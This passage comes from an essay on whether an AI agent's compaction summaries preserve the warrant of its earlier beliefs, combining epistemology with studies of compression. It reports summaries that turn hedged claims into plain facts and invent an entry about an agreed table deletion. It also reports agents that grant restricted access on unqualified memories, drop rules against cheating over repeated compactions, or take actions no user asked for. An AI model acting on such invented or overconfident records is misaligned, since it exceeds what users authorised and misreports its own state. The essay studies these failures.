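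The loss is still serious. If the agent rechecks any claim it is less than 80% confident in, it would have rechecked the 38 weaker claims before compaction. Now it rechecks none and relies on about 15 false claims. If its threshold is 90%, it now rechecks all 100, including 62 that it would previously have used without rechecking. The model caused this loss by writing strong and weak claims in the same way. The present-evidence view did not cause it, and the agent could not recover the distinction under any theory of justification.

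A developer who reads the full transcript can see that some entries in the agent's summary had much better support than others. A preservationist will take this as a sign that the better-supported entries are still better warranted. A present-evidence theorist will reply that the developer has evidence the agent lacks. Both can accept that the agent should treat the entries alike until it finds a reason to distinguish them.

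Neither of Barnett's two examples covers someone who has kept a belief but forgotten the reasons for it. His diary reader has lost both, and the person who recalls Monday's and Tuesday's conclusions has lost nothing. Barnett admits that forgotten evidence may force hard choices but does not settle how to treat it. His argument for levelling therefore applies directly only to an agent that learns its old conclusions afresh from the summary, as a person does from a long-lost diary.

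## Does an agent that reads its own summary still hold the old belief?

If an agent reading its summary is like Barnett's diary reader, who forms new beliefs from an old page, then the agent has no old belief whose warrant memory could preserve. The agent does read its summary as new text, but it reads everything that way. It sends the model the whole record on every call, so the model rereads the contents of the configuration file at each step until compaction removes them. If reading a text as new were enough to end a belief, an agent with its full history would hold no belief for longer than one step, and compaction would make no difference.

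It makes more sense to attribute the belief to the agent, which keeps the text between calls and relies on it. The agent still holds an old belief if it relies on the same content as a premise, and does so because it relied on that content before. The model writes the summary while the full history is in its context, and the next call already includes the summary, so there is no gap like the years between writing a diary and rereading it. It remains uncertain whether a belief survives when one text replaces another.

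### Four conditions and four kinds of compaction

Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's definition of a purely preservative process, which brings in no new subject matter and neither justifies a belief nor strengthens its support. Together with his later work on memory and persons, this suggests four conditions:

1. The content stays the same.
2. The commitment stays the same, so that what the agent held as probable does not come back as settled.
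3. The thinker stays the same, and the step counts as her own.
4. The thinker reasons from the content itself, and does not treat the fact that she has it stored as evidence for it.

Tyler Burge's view of memory helps explain the third condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he thinks that action and perception, like inference, depend on memory that marks states as one's own. For example, a dog may remember where its own bone is, not merely where there is a bone. If you intend to lock the door and your neighbour locks it, you have not carried out your intention. Likewise, "Next: copy the orders table" records an agent's own intention only if that agent formed it, and is an instruction to any other agent.

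| Kind of compaction | Same content | Same commitment | Same thinker | No role as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text summary | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Open | Depends on how the agent uses it |
| Recent turns kept word for word | Yes, unless they refer to text that is gone | Yes, with the same exception | As before compaction | As before compaction |
| Full history saved to a file | Yes | Not shown by the file alone | Open | Usually not met, since the agent opens the file to check something |
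| Encrypted or internal state | Open | Open | Open | Open |

In a plain-text summary, entry (a), the 30-second timeout, keeps all its content except the date. Entry (b), that the memory leak is in the cache module, does not meet the second condition, because the agent had thought this was only probable.

The fourth condition depends on what the agent does next. If it reasons "the timeout is 30 seconds, so I'll wait 35", it is using (a) as a step, whereas "my summary gives 30 seconds, and my summaries are usually right" uses (a) as evidence. The wording around a summary may encourage one or the other. Anthropic begins its default instruction with "You have written a partial transcript" and asks for a summary "so you can continue to make progress", which presents the work before and after compaction as the model's own. Such wording can't make the thinker the same before and after compaction,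 but it invites the model to treat the entries as its own earlier steps.

Keeping some turns word for word protects their contents. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes documentation for a method that keeps all user messages verbatim and replaces everything else with one encrypted item. With this method, the coding agent would still have the user's tentative message about staging, including the hesitation missing from (c). It could also see that no user had agreed to delete the old table, whatever (e) implies. The method would do less for (a), (b) and (d), because the evidence behind them came from files, test runs and a bug report. Even a verbatim message can lose its meaning when the context it relies on is gone, as "Use the second option" does without the list of options.

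A saved history preserves far more than a summary. *Four-Layer Compression*, an anonymous and unofficial guide to the coding agent Claude Code, reproduces a message that tells the resumed agent where to find the full transcript if it needs details from before compaction. The coding agent could find both the unfinished profiling run and the bug report in such a transcript. But the transcript would also contain every guess the agent made and later dropped, so a sentence's presence there does not show that the agent still believes it. And when the agent opens the transcript to check the timeout, it sees the original evidence again, so its memory does not need to have preserved the warrant.

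It is hard to tell how far encrypted compaction meets any of the conditions. OpenAI describes its encrypted item as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning", and according to the documentation quoted on the forum, it preserves the model's "latent understanding". These phrases suggest that the item contains something other than sentences, but OpenAI also calls it "the summary" in its guide, and encryption would hide ordinary prose equally well. OpenAI confirms in the guide that the format is for machines to read, but not that it compresses the model's internal state.

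According to OpenAI, whether compaction keeps the definitions of tools that a developer adds partway through a conversation depends on how it started. Automatic compaction saves the definitions inside the encrypted item, so the model can use the tools straight away, but compaction that the developer requests with an explicit trigger does not save them.

Some methods compress a model's internal state directly. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them when it produces later text. A program can delete some of these numbers and keep the rest, so the model doesn't have to read a new text in place of the old one. Of the four kinds, this is the most direct continuation of earlier processing. But these methods typically choose what to keep by how recent it is or how much attention the model has paid to it, so they can discard something that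 a later question requires.

### If the agent is reading and not remembering

If an agent with a plain-text summary is only a reader, Burge's account of understanding words offers another way for the original warrant to reach the agent. His Acceptance Principle is that a person has a prima facie right to accept what she understands someone to be presenting as true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, intelligible speech or writing is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source can be relied on to present the truth. The hearer need not first establish that the speaker is reliable. Burge still accepts this principle, but he has given up the claim that warrant from other people's words could be a priori.

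In Graham's reading of Burge, the hearer's warrant has two parts. Suppose Sally proves that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who believes her. Rick gains a new warrant of his own, because understanding and accepting what people say is a generally reliable way to form beliefs. That warrant is not enough for knowledge. Rick knows that the number is prime because Sally's proof also helps support his belief, even though he doesn't acquire the proof himself. If Sally had only made a lucky guess, Rick would have a warranted true belief but not knowledge.

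The same could hold for an agent that reads its summary. It would gain a new warrant for entry (a) by accepting it, and its earlier reading of the configuration file would support the entry as Sally's proof supports her words. Entry (b) would still have only three profiling runs to support it, which justify only "probably". So the earlier work could still count toward the agent's warrant even if the agent no longer held its old belief. The main difference from purely preservative memory is that reading adds a warrant.

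This depends on the disputed claim that accepting someone's word can both create and preserve warrant. Graham notes that Albert Casullo thinks it can only create warrant, while Sanford Goldberg thinks it can only preserve it. If Casullo is right, an agent that merely reads its summary has lost the original warrant, so it matters a great deal whether the agent is remembering or just reading.

Longworth examines an argument on Casullo's side. It seems that a reason for believing something must be available to you before you believe it. Someone who remembers meets this condition because she already had her reasons and has kept them. A hearer would have to get the speaker's reasons by accepting what he said, by which point the hearer would already believe it. Longworth replies that some reasons become available only when a person forms the belief they support. He therefore thinks it plausible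 that testimony preserves reasons, though not in the way that memory does.

A reader must also work out what the words mean. Burge distinguishes comprehension, which requires only knowledge of the language, from interpretation, which also requires knowledge of the context. Graham's examples include "2 is a prime number", which anyone who knows English can understand, and "that is brand new", which you can understand only if you see what the speaker is pointing at. The five summary entries require interpretation. Before compaction, the agent knew which library its belief was about. If it has worked with two, it now has to infer which one entry (d) describes as thread-safe, and it may attach the old warrant to the wrong one.

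### Relying on a machine's proof

Burge's argument about words starts from the assumption that intelligible language comes from a rational source. This assumption is less secure for a summary, because a language model can write an intelligible sentence, such as (e), without any basis for it. His 1998 essay "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" is relevant because it concerns relying on a machine.

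In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A computer had to check 1,834 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical, because it depended on the premise that carefully written programs are reliable. Burge disagreed. He thought a mathematician can rely on the program as she relies on her memory in a long proof, without a premise about its reliability. She is entitled to accept its output unless she has reason to doubt it, such as signs that the machine was faulty.

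Appel and Haken's program followed rules that they had chosen and understood, and it did what they would have done by hand with enough time. Its output continued their reasoning, and it would help preservationists if a summary continued the agent's reasoning in the same way. But nobody wrote rules for when a language model should keep the word "probably", so a critic could reasonably say that only a good track record would support trusting the model's summaries. That brings back Tymoczko's empirical premise.

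Being unable to follow the model's workings doesn't by itself rule out warrant, since Rick doesn't know how Sally's brain works either. Burge's principle requires reliability, which developers can sometimes secure by checking a model's output. Mathematicians, for example, can run a language model's proof through a proof checker, a program that tests each step against known rules. A developer could similarly check entry (a) with a short program that looks for the figure 30 in the stored output before the summary replaces it. It would be much harder to write a program that checked whether three profiling runs justified the wording of (b).

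### Notebooks and memory

Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) give a reason to think that reading something can also be a way of remembering it. In their best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with an ordinary memory believes it before she recalls it. J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup extend the point to knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a notebook's contents can be part of what its owner already knows from memory, so he does not learn them again each time he looks.

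Clark and Chalmers think only some written records hold beliefs. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it regularly and easily, trusts what he finds there, and wrote it down because he had accepted it. A summary is available more regularly and easily than the notebook, since it is in the agent's context at every step. Entry (a) also meets the conditions of trust and prior acceptance if the agent relies on it. Entry (e) does not, because the agent had never accepted that anyone agreed to the deletion. The agent had accepted (b), but only in a weaker form. A full transcript on disk meets the conditions less well than the summary, since agents rarely work from it and it includes many things they have rejected.

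Kourken Michaelian objects to an important argument for the extended mind, which holds that a notebook does the same job as human memory because both store information and return it unchanged. Human memory also reconstructs what it stores, he argues, so the two are not alike in the way the argument needs. This is a good objection to counting the saved transcript as memory on the grounds that it returns exactly what went in.

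A model that writes a summary selects, rewords and sometimes adds material, so in this respect a summary resembles human memory more than Otto's notebook does. An extended-mind theorist could use that resemblance to argue that the agent remembers. It would help a preservationist little, because these changes also make the summary less likely to return the same content.

Remembering also differs from reading in the signals that accompany it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. According to this research, people notice how quickly a memory comes to mind and whether it feels like something they know, and these signals affect whether they accept it. An agent gets no comparable signal from a sentence in its summary that states only the belief, although a model could write down how sure it was as a substitute.

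### When another model writes the summary

In an older version of Anthropic's software for developers, the agent's own model wrote the summary by default, but developers could choose another. LiteLLM is software that connects programs to models from many companies, and its *Claude Code* documentation describes a setup in which a separately configured model writes the summary. In its example, Claude Sonnet 5 writes the summaries, and the model that uses them can be Gemini 3.8 Flash.

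Running on the same model is not enough to make the agent that reads a summary the same thinker as the agent that wrote it. Thousands of agents may be running on one model at the same time, and none of them remembers what the others did. If two of them received each other's summaries by mistake, neither would have recovered a belief of its own. Sharing a model may not be necessary either, if the task, the record and the agent's plans continue when a developer switches models.

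Copying an agent makes the condition even harder to apply. With Anthropic's on-demand compaction, the developer receives the summary and puts it at the start of the next request, in place of the messages it covers. She could also start two conversations with it. The two resulting agents would have equally good claims to be the one that read the configuration file. They can't both be identical to the original, but it would be strange if only one of them could rely on entry (a).

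Both copies would have what Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit called "quasi-memory", a state just like memory except that the past it comes from need not be one's own. They hoped to use it to explain personal identity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge argues that this explanation is circular, because only a being that already had genuine memory could have quasi-memories. His argument doesn't settle whether a quasi-memory can carry warrant. The case of the two copies suggests that it can, if summaries carry warrant at all. Someone who insists that the thinker must be the same could reply that both copies are relying on testimony, and whether testimony preserves warrant is itself disputed.

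Who wrote the summary matters more directly for accuracy. A model might preserve its own findings better than another model would, or a stronger model might preserve any model's findings better. Either difference would affect which entries keep their content and force, and developers can measure it.

### Testing a particular system

To test whether an agent still holds a belief, a developer could run it to the point of compaction and then continue it many times, half with the full history and half with the summary. If both groups drew the same conclusions from the belief and gave it up when they met the same contrary evidence, that would be good evidence that its content and the agent's commitment to it had survived. If the agents with the summary dismissed evidence that made the others reconsider, the summarized belief would be firmer than the original.

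The developer could also present the summary as the agent's own notes in some runs and as a stranger's work in others. If the agent reasons directly from the entries in the first case but weighs the summary's reliability in the second, it is treating the entries in the first case as its own earlier steps. If it weighs the summary's reliability in both cases, it is using the summary as evidence, and Burge's fourth condition fails.

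Neither experiment would expose an invented entry that the agent relied on consistently. To find one, the developer has to trace each entry to the step at which the agent first accepted it. She would find such a step for (a), a weaker conclusion for (b) and nothing for (e), so one summary can continue some of an agent's old beliefs, strengthen others and introduce new ones. If the summary is an encrypted item, only the company that holds the key could do this.

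## Do a belief's strength and qualifications survive compression?

The profiling runs gave the coding agent reason to think that the memory leak was probably in the cache module. After compaction, it works from entry (b), which lacks the "probably". Even if the agent still holds its old belief, the retention thesis doesn't settle how much of the warrant remains. The agent needs to know that to decide whether to act on an entry or spend time checking it.

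### How much warrant memory keeps

Preservationists rarely discuss how strongly a remembered belief is justified, as Frise points out, and those who discuss it disagree. Frise reads Owens as holding that a remembered belief is at least as well justified as it was originally, although Owens also thinks that a belief's force should decline as memory becomes less reliable. Michael Huemer thinks the justification eventually weakens. One reason to agree with Huemer is that the longer a person stores a belief, the more can go wrong with it.

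For an agent, the risk depends on how many times a model has rewritten the summary. As an invented example, suppose that an entry was 95% likely to be true at first, that each compaction has a 1% chance of garbling it, and that a garbled entry is as likely to be false as true. After ten compactions, the entry has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of being intact and about a 91% chance of being true. After 50, its chance of being true is about 77%.

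Forgetting the evidence for a belief seems to weaken its warrant, even if the belief itself is copied perfectly. Suppose two historians reached the same conclusion from the same letters, and one still remembers the letters while the other remembers only the conclusion. If memory kept the full degree of warrant, they would be equally well justified. But the historian who can still cite the letters seems to have the stronger case.

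Goldman, whose version of the retention thesis is among the best known, can accept this. His principle is that a retained belief is prima facie justified, so he can fall back on the claim that memory keeps some warrant but not its degree. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* lists Laurence BonJour and Thomas Kelly among the critics of preservationism, and both have chapters in *Goldman and His Critics*, where Goldman replies to each.

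This fallback can fail when a belief is only just warranted. Suppose a belief needs a warrant of 0.9 to count as warranted, and W1 is 0.92. If forgetting the evidence lowers the warrant by even 0.05, W2 is 0.87 and the belief is no longer warranted, contrary to the retention thesis. Goldman could avoid this by counting a belief as prima facie warranted if it has any warrant at all, but then the thesis would no longer show whether a remembered belief is fit to rely on. Frise similarly argues that if the degree can fall below what knowledge requires, preservationism doesn't explain how people know so many things they are not currently thinking about.

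Frise also argues that degrees of justification cause trouble for every version of preservationism. In an example adapted from his, Ada, Ben and Carl each learned long ago, on equally good evidence, that Vermeer came from Delft, and all three still believe it. When they are asked where Vermeer came from, Ada recalls the answer immediately and vividly, Ben recalls it dimly, and Carl can't recall it or even feel that he knows it. Is Carl's belief still as well justified as it was before he was asked?

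Perhaps it is, since everyone sometimes fails to recall a familiar fact and recalls it a minute later. In that case Carl is as well justified as Ada. But Ben seems less well justified than Ada. People are more confident of what they recall easily, and Frise argues that this confidence would be systematically irrational if ease of recall had no bearing on justification. So Ben, who dimly remembers the answer, is less justified than Carl, who can't remember it at all. A preservationist could say that vivid recall gives Ada extra justification, but then merely recalling a belief that fell just short of knowledge could turn it into knowledge. If she instead says that dim recall gives Ben a reason for doubt, then Carl's failure to recall the answer should give him one too.

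The alternative is that Carl's failure lowers his justification. Frise thinks the best explanation would be that memory justifies a belief only if the person is disposed to recall it, and Carl now has some reason to doubt that he is. But Earl Conee and Richard Feldman already hold that a disposition to recall something as known is enough to justify believing it. Frise argues that if preservationists need the disposition anyway, their claim about the past looks unnecessary. A preservationist can fairly reply that the disposition may not be enough, even if it is necessary. A man who came to believe out of spite that his neighbour was a thief may also be disposed to recall this as something he knows.

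Neither Ben nor Carl has a close counterpart among agents. A sentence in a summary is equally legible whether the evidence for it was weak or strong, and a sentence the model left out will not come back a minute later. Two entries can therefore differ in strength only through their wording, so it matters whether the summary keeps words like "probably".

### Sixty claims in two formats

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the way a note records a claim's source and certainty affects whether they survive compression. Kwon wrote 60 claims, each in two versions with the same content. One version gave the source and certainty in an aside, the other in labelled fields. In the first format, the note behind entry (c) might have read "Staging uses the old database (per a user; unconfirmed)". In the second, the claim would be followed by "SOURCE: a user" and "CERTAINTY: unconfirmed"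 on separate lines.

A model compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones, to a total of 25 words in some runs and 12 in others. A model that saw only the compressed text and the claim then judged whether the text presented the claim as established, presented it as qualified, or left it out. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compressed the notes, the claim's standing survived 30.3% of the time if it was written in a labelled field and 14.4% of the time if it was written as an aside. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Each figure comes from 360 trials.

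The difference appears across many claims, not just a few with lucky wordings. On Haiku, the labelled version did better for 37 claims and worse for 2. On Sonnet, it did better for 30 and worse for 8. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing them, and found almost the same gap on Haiku, 28.6% against 13.1%.

A claim can lose its standing either because the model drops the whole claim or because it keeps the claim and drops the qualification. Kwon's results for Haiku at the 25-word limit separate these losses. (The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

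| Format of the note | Kept with its qualification | Kept as plain fact | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Aside | 21% | 28% | 52% |

A summary can make an agent overconfident by restating a qualified claim as plain fact, but not by dropping the claim. Entries (b) and (c) did get into the summary, so the relevant rate is how often surviving claims lose their qualifications. Across both word limits, Haiku kept 132 of the 360 claims with asides and stated 80 of those 132 as plain facts. Sonnet did the same with more than a third of the claims it kept.

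Kwon's results show what a model drops first when it has to shorten a text drastically. They don't estimate how often compaction drops a hedge, because an agent's summary may run to thousands of words. When Kwon allowed more words, the difference between the formats was small, and in early tests the strongest model kept the belief's standing every time in both.

Kwon also tested why the labelled version did better. Labels helped on both models, but padding the aside did not. Writing the qualification as a full sentence raised survival by 12.5 percentage points on Haiku but made almost no difference on Sonnet. A check that used no language model confirmed the labelled version's overall advantage, but it could not detect labels such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", so the evidence about labels in particular comes only from the model's judgements. Labels worked badly when sources disagreed. In one example,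 the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, the account plan listed Berlin as the owner, and the label had only one source field for both.

Restoring a dropped hedge may not help if it is added as an aside. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon asked a model to restore the qualifications it had dropped. The model revised eight of the notes, adding phrases such as "(per informal report)". Compression then removed the additions, and the final verdict was the same for all ten notes.

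Kwon compares labelled fields to the grammar of languages in which a speaker must indicate whether she saw what she's stating, inferred it or heard it from someone. A summary in such a language would distinguish between the timeout the coding agent read in a file, the memory leak location it inferred, and what a user told it about staging.

### What agents do with a hedge

A surviving hedge is useful only if it affects what the agent does. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied this with memory products, which extract statements from conversations and store them for later use. As with a compaction summary, a model rewrites what people said in fewer words, but an agent may consult a memory store in a different session about a different task. Kwon constructed all the scenarios, so they do not show how often such failures happen in real use.

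Kwon tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on one set of conversations in which someone mentioned in passing that Alice had become an admin. By the time the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, handled her requests, she had only the lower clearance of a viewer. When someone corrected the remark later in the same conversation, both products stored the lower clearance, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When nobody corrected it, both products stored an unqualified statement that she had become an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

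Nobody in these conversations was trying to deceive the agent. The remark had been true, but the stored version didn't show how old it was or how casually someone had made it. The missing date may have mattered as much as the missing hedge, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the hedge.

Kwon tested the effect of wording alone by putting the false statement about Alice directly into the prompt, without a memory product. Five models each received 72 requests. Given the flat statement that Alice's clearance was admin, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding that a user had stated this made almost no difference to four of the models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 granted only 47%. When the statement was that Alice was "probably" an admin, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. When the wording included "a user thinks", no model granted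 any.

The models responded to how sure the statement sounded and mostly ignored where it came from. They also ignored some hedges. Four of the five granted as many requests when Alice was described as "reportedly" an admin as when the word was left out. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B usually restated the claim without "reportedly" when explaining their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually noted that nobody had verified the claim, but granted the request anyway. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, granted only about 5% of requests based on this kind of hearsay, so better models may largely solve this part of the problem.

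Instructions can also help. Kwon told the model that wrote the memories to keep each speaker's hedges and sources. When claims were hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on claims people had stated confidently. Anthropic's default compaction instruction contains no such request.

These results concern agents' behaviour. An agent that opens a restricted system because its memory contains an unqualified statement is treating that statement as settled, but the statement has no more warrant than the remark it was based on.

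### Losses over many compactions

Both of Kwon's studies involve a single rewriting, but an agent on a long task may compact its history dozens of times. The best evidence on repeated losses comes from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, which tracked the three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The models wrote these summaries under an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

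A rule that survived one compaction seems to have had a better than average chance of surviving the next. If each compaction had removed a random third of the remaining rules, under 2% would have been left after ten, or (2/3)¹⁰. Instead, 1.07 of the three rules remained, or about 36%. The first summary kept 69%, so the next nine rounds each removed an average of only about 7% of the rules that were left.

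The share of rules kept could fall steeply at first and then slowly because some rules are easier to keep, such as those the model has already worked into its list of next steps. But differences between models could produce the same pattern. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. If one model loses most of its rules at once and another keeps most of them, the combined curve will fall steeply and then slowly even if no rule is easier to keep than another. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably account for more of the later summaries, and the combined curve does not follow one fixed group of runs.

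If hedges behave like rules, the first compaction matters most. A "probably" left out of the first summary is lost, because later summaries start from the unhedged version, while one that is kept might last through many more. Nobody has yet shown this for hedges, which may be easier to lose than rules because a sentence still makes sense without the hedge.

Task scores mostly held up despite these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. But on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The tasks had fixed goals, and the agents could reread their work in files, so an agent can score well even if its summary preserves little warrant.

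Saving the full history to a file did not improve scores on any of the three benchmarks. On PaperBench it made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These results don't rule out using a saved history to recover a dropped "probably", but an agent that reads the unqualified claim has no particular reason to look for one.

The choice of model to write the summary sometimes affected scores. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well with summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as with its own, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by more than half, to 0.18, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Opus may have done better because the same company makes both Claude models. These scores do not show whether Haiku's summaries lost facts, hedges or something else the GPT models needed.

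### Fifteen thousand web addresses

Sometimes a model can tell beforehand that it will lose nearly everything in compression. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. They told the model that it would later have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list, and that it could store them in whatever form worked best. They then asked 200 questions in each of three runs, half of them about addresses from the list. The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. With the whole list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

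The summaries were only about 1,800 characters long. A Bloom filter of that size, a compact data structure designed for such questions, would get about a third of the answers wrong, and the theoretical minimum is about a quarter. The model therefore wrote too little to allow accurate answers, and it also used the space poorly. It described the addresses in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal. It put the number of addresses at more than 8,000 in one run and at tens of thousands in another.

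The retention thesis does not apply to most of these addresses. Before compaction the model could tell that a given address was on the list, but afterwards it had no belief about that address for memory to preserve. In each summary, though, it accurately wrote that it could not store the set without loss and would get some answers wrong. The coding agent has no such warning that anything is missing from entry (b). A model may more easily notice that it is discarding thousands of addresses than that it is discarding one adverb.

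The experiment doesn't show whether such a warning makes an agent more careful, because the model had to answer each question yes or no and couldn't reply that it didn't know.

### What entries (b) and (c) are still worth

Suppose that, for entry (c), the user had written, "I think staging is still on the old database, but I'd have to check", and that this made it 70% likely that staging used the old database. The model then wrote, "Staging uses the old database." If memory preserves warrant in full, the agent still has the warrant the remark gave it, and by the anti-generation thesis it has no more than that unless it has gained new support. But when the agent reads the unqualified entry, it might be 98% confident, in which case compaction would have raised its confidence without raising its warrant.

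The difference can change what the agent should do. Suppose checking which database staging uses takes one minute, and a wrong assumption wastes 30 minutes of testing. At 70% confidence, the agent would lose nine minutes on average by not checking, so it should check. At 98%, it would lose only 36 seconds on average, so checking seems not to be worth the minute. Goldman's fallback doesn't help the agent decide, because "some warrant" is compatible with either figure.

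A present-evidence theorist would instead give the entry as much confidence as such unhedged entries usually deserve, which may be more or less than the original remark deserved. But both sides can agree that the agent would have been better off keeping the user's own words.

None of the experiments measures warrant directly. Kwon's compression test shows what a reader can recover from a text, and the access-control test shows how agents act on it. Two agents could have the same text and act the same way even if one originally had much better evidence. The results still bear on warrant if, as Burge holds, memory preserves it only when the process is reliable and works normally. A process that drops the qualification from 80 of 132 surviving claims does not reliably preserve how firmly a person or an agent held them, even if it preserves the claims themselves. An agent with such a process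 may keep its warrant for thinking it likely that staging uses the old database, but not for treating the matter as settled.

Hearsay like the user's remark seems especially at risk. Kwon cites an earlier study in which stored memories lost the standing of 55% of claims from conversational hearsay, compared with 7% of claims from business email. Keeping the source would also not be enough. In the access-control experiment, most models acted on "a user states" much as they acted on a bare assertion, so "A user said that staging uses the old database" might lead the agent to the same mistake. "A user thinks that staging uses the old database, but has not checked" would be safer, because the statement itself includes the doubt.

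In entry (b), by contrast, the doubt was the agent's own. Keeping the word "probably" would prevent the worst error, but it could mean anything from 55% to 95%, so the summary would still preserve only a rough degree of confidence. Goldman's fallback describes this situation well, because the agent would keep some warrant but lose track of exactly how much.

The model could do better by writing that three finished runs pointed to the cache module and that a fourth broke off early. The agent could then reassess its confidence and see that repeating the fourth run was the obvious next step. But the summary would then contain part of the evidence as well as the belief, so the agent would not have to rely on memory to preserve a degree of warrant whose grounds it had forgotten.

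## What warrants a summary entry that the agent never believed before?

The agent had no earlier belief corresponding to entry (e), "Delete the old table, as agreed", so any warrant it has for the entry must be new. Lackey's driver at least saw the construction work before he formed a belief about it, but here there was no agreement for the agent to notice.

Sensible entries can be new in the same way. Suppose the coding agent has copied six of eight tables without ever counting them, and the model writes "Two tables remain to be copied." The agent did not believe this before compaction either, but the entry seems well supported. A theory that allows warrant for new content has to explain how this entry differs from (e).

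### How much of a summary has no source

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined summaries written with the compaction method of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and did tasks in simulated apps, such as replying to a friend or adding up payments to roommates. It attempted each of 90 tasks three times, which produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. Min and Chen counted an entry as supported if its content came from something the apps had returned or from the previous summary, and they used a separate model, Jev, to judge this.

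| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as file names and dates | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Models write unsupported entries partly because developers ask for decisions or next steps. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction instructions from agent systems, and 21 included such a request. To list next steps, a model has to reason about the task as well as report what happened. Each summary had about four unsupported decisions or to-do items, and only a fifth of these reappeared in the next summary, so the model was mostly writing new ones each time.

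The figure for user requests greatly overstates how much the model invented. Min and Chen did not count the task instruction as a source, because the agent still has it after compaction, so even a faithful copy of the user's request could count as unsupported. OpenClaw puts the task at the top of the user-requests section in every summary, which would account for about half of the 1,384 entries. Jev also mislabelled supported entries as unsupported. In a check on 300 decisions and to-do items, it recognised only 64% of the supported ones.

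The measure can also count an invented entry as supported. This happens when the model copies the entry into its next summary, because the previous summary then counts as a source. The share of unsupported entries fell from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% in third and later ones, partly because earlier summaries had become a source.

### When the agent acts on an unsupported entry

The agent failed in 44 of the 270 runs. Min and Chen set aside nine failures on tasks whose official solution was faulty, and had language models trace the other 35 back to the action that caused each one. In 29 of the 35, that action carried out a specific summary entry. What the apps had returned supported only four of these entries, contradicted three, and gave no support for the other 22. The failures were not independent, since nine came from variants of a single task.

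In 15 runs, the summary restated the task with a different meaning. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send Leslie "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including some she had not asked for. In five other runs, the summary added something to deliver. In one of these, a user wanted a refund for a payment. The summary added a step to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted an answer to a task that called for none.

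These results do not show that unsupported entries are usually wrong. Agents carry out to-do items, and most to-do items had no source whether or not the run succeeded. Of the 29 entries, 22 (76%) were unsupported, not far above the 68% for to-do items in general. Min and Chen also checked a sample of decisions and to-do items, counting an entry as correct if following it would not violate any of the benchmark's checks. They found that 92.2% of the supported entries and 90.6% of the unsupported ones were correct.

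Even so, deleting unsupported entries helped. Min and Chen's filter splits a new summary into entries and finds the app outputs most relevant to each. It then uses Jev to estimate the probability that the entry contains information from those outputs or the previous summary. It deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. On a new set of tasks in the same simulated apps, the filter raised the share that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts from 64.3% to 73.2%. Without compaction, the share was 78.6%. The filter raised MiniMax-M3's share by 7.1 percentage points. On a benchmark of office tasks, the gains were 5.3 points for Luna and 2.1 for MiniMax-M3.

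The filter can help even though most of the entries it deletes are correct, because the agent still has the user's own words. The agent loses little when an accurate paraphrase is deleted, and deleting an inaccurate one can prevent a failure. One user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted that entry in two of three runs. With the entry gone, it worked from the original request and correctly changed the answer for meditation to "no" in all three.

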